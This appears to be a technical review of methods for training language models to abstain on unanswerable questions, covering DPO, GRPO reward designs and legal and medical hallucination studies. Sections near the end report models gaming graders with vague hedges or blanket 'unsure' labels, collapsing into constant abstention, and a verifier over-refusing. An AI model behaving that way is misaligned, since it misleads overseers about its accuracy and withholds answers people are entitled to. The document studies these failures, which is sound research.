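| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with and without the passages; the reference answer |

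In the model-only case, for example, one pair prefers "blocked drain hose" to "open door". KnowPAT likewise ranked answers based on misleading facts last.

Training minimizes the sum of three losses:

L = L_DPO + 1.0 × L_SFT + 0.5 × L_case

L_DPO is the loss on the preference pairs, and L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. L_case is the loss for a small added output layer that predicts which of the four cases a question belongs to. It equals −log of the probability the layer gives to the correct case, so it is 1.39 if the layer gives all four cases equal probability and 0.22 if it gives the correct case a probability of 80%.

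### What the training changed

The main test used 3,000 questions from three general data sets. Counting both correct answers and abstentions on "neither" questions as right, the accuracy of the system based on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 46.2% to 64.1%. Its abstention F1, where recall is the share of "neither" questions that the system declined, rose from 0 to 63.3. The share of answerable questions that it answered correctly fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. The systems based on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B also ended at about 65% accuracy.

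These rates imply the following shares of all questions:

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46.2% | 41.9% |
| Wrong answer | 53.8% | 22.1% |
| Appropriate abstention | 0% | 22.2% |
| Needless abstention | 0% | 13.8% |

Any correct answers to "neither" questions count as wrong, because the scoring gives no credit for them. The trained system has the higher expected score at any error penalty λ above about 0.14. But only 65.5% of its answers count as correct, so they are worth giving only if λ is below about 1.9. A support desk with λ = 4 would do better with no system.

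Simpler training achieved much of the gain. When Sun and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on the same data and then put three worked examples in the prompt, accuracy reached 59.7% and abstention F1 reached 57.9. With the worked examples but no new training, the model never abstained.

Labels from both sources also worked better than labels from one. Accuracy was 58.9% when the researchers used only the passages to decide which questions to decline, and 45.8% when they used only the model's memory.

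They then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Removed | Accuracy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 63.7% | 63.3 |
| DPO loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 55.7 |
| SFT loss | 37.1% | 54.6% | 6.7 |
| Case-prediction loss | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.6 |
| All "neither" questions | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0 |
| All wrong answers among the rejected responses | 58.2% | 68.5% | 52.1 |

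Without the SFT loss, the system almost stopped abstaining. Cheng and colleagues added a small SFT loss to DPO for a similar reason. Without the DPO loss, the system abstained too much. The case-prediction loss made little difference, so a team could leave it out of a first version.

### Rejecting a correct answer

For "neither" questions, one preference pair ranks "I don't know" above the reference answer. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding a correct but unsupported answer may encourage speculation. This is consistent with evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to guess.

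When the search doesn't find the needed information, the strict all-ten rule puts some questions the model usually gets right into the "neither" group. Training then makes a useful answer to them less likely. Grading errors, including mistaken judgments by GPT-4o, can have the same effect.

None of the ablations removed this pair, so its contribution is unknown. Using the pair only when the model got none of the ten answers right would be more cautious.

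### One test on biomedical questions

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their three main data sets are general and that specialist use needs further study. An appendix reports one specialist test, on the biomedical question set PubMedQA. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 56.6% and abstention F1 rose from 0 to 54.5, but the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 72.6% to 59.1%. The gain is smaller than on general questions. The original LLaMA-2-7B, without either round of fine-tuning, scored 50.7%.

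Another appendix shows that accuracy depends on the training questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a system trained on the three general sets answered 30.4% of the answerable questions correctly. Training on HotpotQA itself raised this to 52.0%. A hospital or support desk therefore has good reason to build the pairs from its own questions and documents.

### Answering only from the evidence

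*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule under which the model may answer only if the retrieved passages support the answer. The model can use its memory to interpret a passage but not to replace a missing one, so it should decline the model-only question about E41.

They train the model on three versions of each question:

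| Passages in the prompt | Target response |
|---|---|
| The right manual page | Blocked drain hose |
| The right page and the other machine's page | Blocked drain hose |
| Only the other machine's page | Insufficient information |

The question is the same each time, so the model can't learn to abstain from its topic or wording. The version with both pages discourages the model from abstaining whenever documents disagree. The method needs no preference pairs, and its loss is simply:

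L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 0.5 × ℓ₃

Each ℓ is −log of the probability that the model gives to the target response in one version, in the order of the table.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 sets of three and tested it on 863 other questions, each asked once with supporting passages and once without. The table averages the results over four general data sets:

| Method | Correct when the passages support an answer | Still answers when they don't |
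|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks the model to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Training on answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Training with abstentions attached to unrelated passages | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Training on abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| All three versions | 66.1% | 0% |

The model learned to abstain on every unsupported question with almost no loss of accuracy. The abstention examples worked much better when their passages resembled what a failed search returns. The prompt was least effective on single-fact trivia, where the model answered 99.6% of unsupported questions, probably because it had memorized many of the answers. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave nearly the same results as Qwen3-8B.

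When a question needed two or more documents and the prompt contained only one, the trained model still answered 83% of the time. For example, the search might find a dishwasher page saying "E41: see drainage faults" but not the page on drainage faults, and the model would name a part anyway. Real searches often find only some of the documents needed, so the 0% figure is far too optimistic for a working system. Adding partly supported questions to the abstention examples is an obvious remedy, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

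They also trained Qwen3-8B with their own version of Divide-Then-Align. The model answered every unsupported question and got only 33.7% of the supported ones right. Divide-Then-Align permits answers from memory, but a model this inaccurate can hardly have known the answers to all the unsupported questions. The two papers used different models and data, and the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the failure. A team that tries either method should check early in training that the model has begun to abstain.

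### Which rule suits law, medicine and support

The two rules differ only on model-only questions, which made up 7% of the roughly 17,000 test questions that Sun and colleagues sorted for LLaMA-2-7B. Newer models store more facts, so an evidence-only rule would now lose more correct answers on general questions. It would lose very few on questions about a company's private manuals, because those facts were not in the model's training data.

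The evidence-only rule suits legal research best. A lawyer has to read and cite an authority, so an answer from the model's memory saves little work even when it is right. The model may also have been trained before a ruling that changed the law.

In medicine, the same rule suits doses, drug interactions and current guidelines, because these change and a clinician can check them against a source. The system could still supply background from memory, such as what an enzyme does, if it marks that part as unsourced. The case for the rule is weaker when abstaining also does harm, as with the suspected poisoning at night.

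A support desk can require documents for some answers and let the model give others from memory. Fault codes, settings and warranty terms should come from the documents, since they vary between products. The model's memory is often good enough for general steps, such as clearing a browser's cache. The desk can measure the model's accuracy on questions it answers without documents, and allow answers from memory only where that accuracy exceeds the desk's answer threshold.

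### MedTrust-RAG: checking medical evidence before answering

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, add a separate model that checks the evidence. The system answers multiple-choice medical questions as follows:

1. It retrieves 32 documents from PubMed abstracts, textbooks and other medical sources.
2. A verifier model either writes out reasoning with a citation for each statement or declares the evidence insufficient and lists what is missing.
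3. If something is missing, the system adds it to the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
4. A second model chooses an answer from the verified reasoning.

The researchers trained the verifier with DPO on more than 17,000 examples. The preferred responses, written by GPT-4, were either cited reasoning that led to the correct answer or a statement that the evidence was insufficient. The rejected responses covered four types of error:

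| Error | What goes wrong | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The statement doesn't follow from the cited documents | From 57.9% to 43.0% on MedQA |
| Over-refusal | The verifier finds the evidence insufficient when it is sufficient | From 63.3% to 49.1% on MedMCQA |
| Missing answer | The reasoning leaves out what is needed to choose an option | Down 8.1 percentage points on MedQA and 6.7 on MMLU-Med |
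| Misattribution | The citation points to the wrong document | Low throughout, and 0.6% on MedQA after DPO |

MedMCQA and MMLU-Med, like MedQA, are sets of medical exam questions. Even after training, the verifier refused in about half of the MedMCQA cases that this measure covers, although the documents contained enough evidence. These rates come from a model that judges whether one text supports another, and the researchers had used the same model to build the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect that model's errors.

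For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on the three exams rose to 64.1%, from 61.4% with the best competing retrieval method, and for Qwen3-8B it rose to 72.6% from 70.2%. DPO usually did better than supervised fine-tuning, but on MedQA with Llama it was slightly worse (62.3% against 63.1%).

These results provide little evidence about how well the whole system abstains. If the verifier rejects the evidence in all three rounds, the system answers from the model's memory. Exams reward answering anyway, but in a clinic the system would be giving unsupported answers to questions on which its own check had failed. The clinic could have the system abstain instead, but would first need to reduce the verifier's over-refusal.

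### How often legal research tools are wrong

Retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them, as web search did in HalluHard. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial legal tools on more than 200 questions between March and May 2024. They called a response hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Incomplete responses included refusals and correct statements without a source.

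| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | About 17% |

A system that abstains often can still be unreliable when it answers. Ask Practical Law AI frequently abstained, yet about half of its answers were hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, so it often lacked the relevant law. Even Lexis+ AI's answers were worth giving only at a λ below about 3.8, well below the law office's 6.9.

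Finding a relevant passage is harder in law than in trivia because a rule may come from the wrong state, or a later court may have overturned it. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as valid, citing the case that had overturned it. Checking only whether a passage contains the answer could let such a response through. Labels for legal training data therefore also need to record whether the authority is still valid and applies in the right court.

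The commercial products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) lists two later ones that the study did not cover, Protégé from Lexis and CoCounsel from West. The benchmarking firm Vals AI also left them out of a test because their makers did not take part, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). On the test's 210 questions, three smaller legal tools were 79–81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and lawyers 71%. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), independent tests of legal AI appear slowly, and each covers only certain tools and tasks.

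Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report the newest error rates for complete retrieval systems in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, though they tested research systems, not commercial products. They combined two search methods with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code (8%) and a rate of 20% on the GDPR. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, which a reader could easily miss.

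The same GPT-5 system's rate on the civil code rose to 34% on a separate set of 142 questions written by a legal expert. Many systems also accepted false premises in questions, such as the premise that the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry.

The exact percentages are uncertain. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, Das and colleagues report contradicted claims in 16.6% of answers but unsupported or contradicted claims in 8.3%. The second category includes the first, so its percentage can't be smaller if both come from the same judgments.

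*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) is a narrower test that covers the "neither" case directly. Demir gave models passages that cite a court case and asked which of several holdings (legal rules established by a court's decision) the case was cited for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right response was "none of these". This resembles a search that returns only documents similar to the one needed.

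Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best of the six, and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose a holding 81% of the time. These are inexpensive models run with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also tested *decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in only 30% of the items without a correct one, but it also declined to answer 26% of the items with one.

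Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items when the system accepted Gemini's choice only if a decision model agreed. Correct responses hardly changed (from 78.5% to 78.0%), but unnecessary reviews by a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Requiring agreement is therefore the better choice if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When a wrong citation was counted as ten times as bad, the best setting for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

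## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

Preference pairs depend on labels made before training, which go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores new answers throughout training, so the reward can reflect what the model currently knows. The team still has to decide how to reward each outcome, and a poor choice can train the model never to abstain or to abstain on everything.

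### Two reward values or three

The simplest reward has two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. As in the example of the lucky guess, training with this reward discourages abstention whenever a group contains a correct answer. If the group contains no correct answer, all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely.

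Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on Natural Questions. The share of correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but abstentions fell from 6.0% to zero, and the other 43.7% of answers were wrong.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to an error penalty λ of 1. An abstention scores above its group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so training applies the 50% answer threshold to each group. A group discourages abstention only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones, although the paper describes every group with a correct answer as doing so. For example, in a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5 and each abstention gets an advantage of +0.71.

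They trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. These are the results on CRAG's test questions for Llama 3.1 8B with the web pages in the prompt:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 51% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
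| DPO | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% | 54% |
| DPO, best of four repeated rounds | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% | 66% |
| GRPO, two values | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| GRPO, three values (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

TruthRL produced 3.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the two-valued reward but 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, so its expected score is higher at any λ above about 0.2. On the questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the models trained by supervised fine-tuning or with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of them wrongly. On average, TruthRL's answers still score higher than abstaining only if λ is below about 2.9. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did only a little better after the same training, with 57.9% correct and 17.3% wrong.

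The comparison with direct preference optimization (DPO) is less informative than it looks, because the DPO data probably contained few pairs in which abstention was the preferred response. When building the pairs, Wei and colleagues counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question that the model gets right 1% of the time had a 92% chance of counting as known. Repeating DPO with fresh pairs helped for three rounds, but in the fourth the share of wrong answers rose from 29.5% to 33.9%.

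Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, which are equivalent to training with a different λ:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 is best because it gives the largest difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers. But that difference is the expected score at λ = 1, the λ that a reward of 0 trains for. Above a λ of about 1.7, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 does better. Still, only 76% of its answers were right, below the 80% conditional accuracy that the support desk needs at λ = 4.

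### How training collapses into constant abstention

Three values can produce the opposite failure. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43:

- Advantage of each abstention: (0 + 0.75) / 0.43 = +1.73
- Advantage of each wrong answer: (−1 + 0.75) / 0.43 = −0.58

Training therefore makes abstention more likely on this question, as it should if the model can't answer it. But the same parameters produce the responses to every other question, so "I don't know" also becomes more likely on questions the model could have answered.

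A smaller penalty doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. Whether a wrong answer earns −0.1 or −100, the two abstentions in this group each get an advantage of +1.73. The advantage is larger when abstentions are rarer, and a single abstention among seven wrong answers gets +2.65.

To see how common such groups are, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on NQ and on trivia. They excluded groups with no abstentions and groups whose responses all had the same outcome, since the latter don't affect training. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions. This is expected if a model tends to say "I don't know" on questions it can't answer, because few of those groups will include a correct answer. So early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention encourage it.

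In the runs with the three-valued reward, accuracy dropped early at all three batch sizes (64, 128 and 256). With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. It could not recover, because when all eight responses in a group abstain, they receive the same reward and their advantages are all 0.

Wei and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 but report no such collapse in their main runs. Without retrieval, their Llama model's correct answers on NQ stayed level (43.9% before training and 43.8% after), while wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%. When Gao and colleagues trained with the same reward on NQ's own training questions, correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9% and wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%. One difference is that Wei and colleagues let the model reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues had it answer directly in at most 64 tokens. Reasoning may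 produce more groups with a correct answer, but neither team tested this. A team that copies the three rewards may not get the published balance between answers and abstentions.

### KARL: a reward that depends on the group

Wei and colleagues tried to improve TruthRL by giving abstention a positive reward on questions that they had labeled as unknown before training. This did not help, which they attribute to the labels staying fixed while the model changed. KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, makes a new label each time the model answers a question, using the eight responses that GRPO samples anyway:

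| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the eight is correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is correct | – | −1 | +1 |

The next table compares the advantage that an abstention gets under each reward:

| Group of eight responses | Two values | Three values | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.38 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
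| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | −1.29 | −0.71 | −1.29 |

KARL's reward matches the three-valued reward in the first group, so on its own it doesn't remove the early push toward abstention. It differs in the second group, where it discourages abstention on questions the model seldom gets right. This is a drawback at a high λ.

KARL deals with the early push by splitting training into two stages:

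1. **Exploration.** Half of the questions use the two-valued reward and half use KARL's reward. On the first half, groups of wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The model learns to recall more facts, while the second half keeps it from losing abstention altogether.
2. **Calibration.** All the questions use KARL's reward. On questions that the model still never gets right, training turns wrong answers into abstentions.

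Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 NQ questions and switched stages halfway through. They then changed one part of the procedure at a time and tested Llama 3.1 8B on NQ:

| Procedure | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Calibration only | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Exploration only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Exploration with only the two-valued reward, then calibration | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

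The calibration stage alone gives almost the same result as the three-valued reward (34.9% correct and 11.5% wrong), so most of KARL's advantage on these questions comes from the exploration stage. The last row shows the opposite of the collapse. The model had stopped abstaining by the end of its exploration stage, and the calibration stage could not bring abstention back because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces.

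### KARL's results on general and biomedical questions

Gao and colleagues compared KARL with their own versions of the other methods, all trained on NQ. BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions, tests whether what the model learned carries over to a specialist field. The results are again for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | NQ correct | NQ wrong | NQ abstained | BioASQ correct | BioASQ wrong | BioASQ abstained |
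|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 65.6% |
| RLKF | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

KARL cut wrong answers on BioASQ from 43.9% to 9.5% and slightly raised the share of correct ones, even though its training questions came from general web searches. This is some of the best evidence that abstention training can carry over to a specialist field. However, BioASQ questions have short factual answers and don't cover advice about a patient.

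Gao and colleagues rank the methods by the reliability score, which puts KARL first, but a team needs to rescore the results at its own λ. The table gives the total score per 100 BioASQ questions for the support desk (λ = 4), the law office (6.9) and the clinic (16.5), with λ = 1 for comparison:

| Training | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 6.9 | λ = 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 12 | −120 | −247 | −669 |
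| R-Tuning | 21 | 2 | −17 | −79 |
| RLKF | 14 | −73 | −157 | −437 |
| Two-valued reward | 32 | −70 | −169 | −495 |
| TruthRL | 35 | 23 | 11 | −27 |
| KARL | 48 | 20 | −8 | −99 |

Per 100 questions, KARL gives 18.7 more correct answers than TruthRL and 5.5 more wrong ones, so it scores higher than TruthRL only when λ is below 18.7 / 5.5, or about 3.4. The two-valued reward scores highest only when λ is below about 0.3. When λ is above 9.75, no model scores better than abstaining on every question.

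The best method therefore depends on λ, and the crossover point varies with the model and the questions. It is 1.5 for Llama on NQ. It is 1.2 for Qwen2.5 7B on BioASQ, because that model answered 43.0% of questions correctly and 21.8% incorrectly after training with KARL, compared with 25.2% and 7.0% with TruthRL.

It is also unclear whether KARL's model is better at recognizing which questions it can answer. On BioASQ, TruthRL's model answered 43% of the questions and got 91% of those right. KARL's answered another 24%, and about 77% of the extra answers were right. The model trained with the two-valued reward also answered the remaining 33%, and got about 25% of those right. A single model would show much the same pattern as its confidence cut-off was lowered. Gao and colleagues did not compare the models at equal coverage, which would settle the question.

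The score at λ = 1 shows that KARL solves a real training problem. TruthRL's three-valued reward is designed for exactly this penalty, yet the model trained with it scored 35, while KARL's model scored 48. Training with TruthRL's reward had made the model abstain more than that reward could justify.

### Rewarding confidence in each answer

TruthRL and KARL both train the model to replace an answer with an abstention. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* proposes a method called FiSCoRe, in which the model always writes an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure". The system treats "unsure" as an abstention and can drop the answer. For each training question:

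1. The model generates ten answers, each with its own confidence label.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy.
3. An answer earns a confidence reward if it says "sure" and its group has at least five members, or if it says "unsure" and its group has fewer.
4. A correct answer earns a separate reward with four times the weight of the confidence reward. The correct format also earns points.

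Suppose ten answers to the coke question split into six for 24.8, three for 28.0 and one for 26.0. Training then favors "sure" after 24.8 and "unsure" after the other two figures, whereas KARL gives the whole question one label. The method's weakness is that it would also reward "sure" after 28.0 if six of the ten answers agreed on that figure, because the reward for correctness doesn't depend on the confidence label.

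To judge the result, the paper compares each question before and after training:

| Original model's answer | Correct after training | Wrong after training | Abstains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("known") | Knowledge kept | Knowledge lost | Needless abstention |
| Wrong ("unknown") | No count | Error remains | Appropriate abstention |

This table is a useful check for any abstention training, because accuracy can fall through either lost knowledge or needless abstention, and the two need different remedies. The paper has no count of questions that go from wrong to correct, but some must exist, since Llama 3 8B's accuracy on ParaRel, the set it trained on, rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. A team that uses the table needs to count those questions too.

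The paper combines an F1 score for answering known questions with one for declining unknown ones. For Llama 3 8B, FiSCoRe scored below R-Tuning on ParaRel (74.3 against 79.0) but well above it on three datasets not used in training, for example 70.8 against 49.5 on trivia. Training on a single type of question thus carried over better with this reward than with supervised targets. FiSCoRe took 35 seconds to process a batch of 100 trivia questions, compared with 16 for R-Tuning, because the model writes out an answer even when it abstains.

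### REIN: abstaining after reasoning

A model that reasons at length can fail because it lacks a fact or because it makes a mistake in its reasoning. In the second case, it may be able to correct the mistake, and abstaining would lose an answer it could have given. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write their reasoning, then a short reflection on whether the conclusion is reliable, and finally either an answer or "I don't know".

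The reflection earns +1 if its verdict on the draft conclusion is right and −1 if it is wrong. Excluding the points for format and reflection, a correct answer earns 12, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns −4 if any of 16 sampled answers is correct or 4 if none is. This reward for abstaining resembles KARL's. If the model gets a question right at least once in 16 tries, abstaining earns less than answering wrongly, whereas a clinic would want it to earn more.

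The researchers trained on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, and tested on those and on harder mathematics, common-sense questions and science exams. This table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Wrong drafts that the reflection endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format | 84.6% | 15.2% | 28% |
| With the reflection reward | 85.2% | 14.8% | 19% |
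| With the abstention reward | 84.3% | 9.2% | 20% |
| With both (REIN) | 85.0% | 8.8% | 11% |

The abstention reward accounts for nearly all of the drop in wrong answers. The reflection reward mainly makes the model's verdict on its own reasoning more accurate, which could help a reader who sees the verdict. Across the four tests, REIN's model produced 747 wrong drafts. It corrected 82, abstained after 210 and still gave a wrong answer after 455.

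Huang and colleagues also ran TruthRL on the same data. In all eight comparisons, with two models and four tests, REIN gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Unlike KARL's lead on BioASQ, REIN's lead holds at every λ. There is reason for some caution about the figures. In a supplementary table, all 12 results for an untrained DeepSeek model are identical to those for Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one of the two rows must be a mistake. The tests also include no medical, legal or product questions. On the harder mathematics, only 61% of the answers Qwen gave after REIN training were right.

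### Warning signs during training

The average reward can rise while the model becomes useless, so a team needs to log the shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses at every step. If abstentions rise quickly while correct answers fall, the model has probably begun to collapse into always abstaining. The team can go back to a checkpoint from before the drop and restart with a larger batch or an exploration stage like KARL's. Waiting is risky because a model that always abstains gets no further training signal.

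If abstentions disappear from the samples, the reward can't bring them back. This can happen when the training questions are too easy. Gao and colleagues trained one version of KARL on questions that the model already got right about 90% of the time. That version abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. A version trained on questions that the model got right about 10% of the time did almost as well as the standard one. A specialist team whose model already knows most of its training material therefore has to add questions that the model fails on.

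It is also worth logging the share of groups in which every response earns the same reward, because these groups use computing time and teach the model nothing. If the share keeps growing, the team can replace questions that the model always gets right or always declines.

Estimates of the model's knowledge boundary are unreliable when the groups of sampled responses are small. When Gao and colleagues sampled four responses per question instead of eight, more answerable questions looked unanswerable, and correct answers on NQ fell from 42.7% to 32.2%. Sixteen responses gave no improvement over eight. Huang and colleagues, however, calculate that if every response in a group is wrong, the model's chance of being right is, with 95% confidence, below 31% for a group of eight and below 17% for a group of 16. Either bound justifies abstaining at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%.

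A faulty grader can cause excessive abstention that looks like a problem with the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered none correctly. A rule that rejects correct answers in unexpected wording penalizes the model for those answers, so abstaining becomes its safest option. If abstentions rise sharply, it is worth checking by hand a sample of the answers marked wrong before changing the reward.

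A model can also learn to exploit a grader. Gao and colleagues found that when a single language model classified every response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, training produced vague responses. The grader counted these as correct if they happened to include the answer and as abstentions if they did not, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. Their solution was to search for abstention phrases first and send only the remaining responses to the grader. This doesn't catch every hedge. In one of their examples, KARL's model describes a database as "often a bibliographic or index database", and the grader accepts this as correct. A specialist who reads a few dozen responses from each checkpoint can notice such wording before it becomes common.

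Under FiSCoRe, a model can similarly earn the full confidence reward by giving varied wrong answers and marking them all "unsure". When the researchers removed the reward for correct answers, the model abstained on almost every question. A high confidence reward is therefore a good sign only if the model also remains accurate on the questions it could answer before training.

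## Choosing the reward: two training studies on medical exam questions

A team that avoids these failures still has to choose how heavily to penalize wrong answers in the reward. Two studies trained small models on medical exam questions with several rewards, and their results show how the rates of correct, wrong and abstained responses change with the penalty. Both used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

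### Logic puzzles and mathematics first

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method *reinforced hesitation*. They train a separate model for each λ, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. They use Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the penalty still matters in a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions.

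The first experiments used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Qwen3-1.7B got about 15% of the test puzzles wrong when the penalty for an error, λ, was 0, and at most a few percent wrong when λ was 1 or more. At λ = 20 it abstained on every puzzle. In the run at λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and fell back to about 10% by step 300, so a sudden rise in abstention doesn't always end with the model abstaining on everything.

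The second experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 problems:

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

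The first increase in λ removed 5.2 percentage points of wrong answers and only 0.9 points of correct ones. The last increase removed 2.5 points of wrong answers and 19 points of correct ones, which is worthwhile only if the actual penalty for an error is above about 7.6. If that penalty is between 0.2 and 5.7, the model trained at λ = 1 has the highest expected score. The best λ for training can thus differ from the actual penalty.

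These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. On the other hand, 10% to 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

### The medical results

For the medical experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 MedMCQA questions, after a short warm-up that taught it the answer format. They tested each model on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on the 1,273 MedQA questions, which played no part in training. The two sets look very different. The median MedMCQA test question has 11 words, while the median MedQA question describes a patient in 114. The table averages 16 sampled answers per question, and the model abstained on the remainder:

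| λ in training | Answer threshold | MedMCQA correct | MedMCQA wrong | MedMCQA conditional accuracy | MedQA correct | MedQA wrong | MedQA conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 59.3% | 42.8% | 32.8% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 75.5% | 18.9% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 85.7% |

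At λ = 10 the model abstained on 99.6% of MedMCQA questions and 99.5% of MedQA questions.

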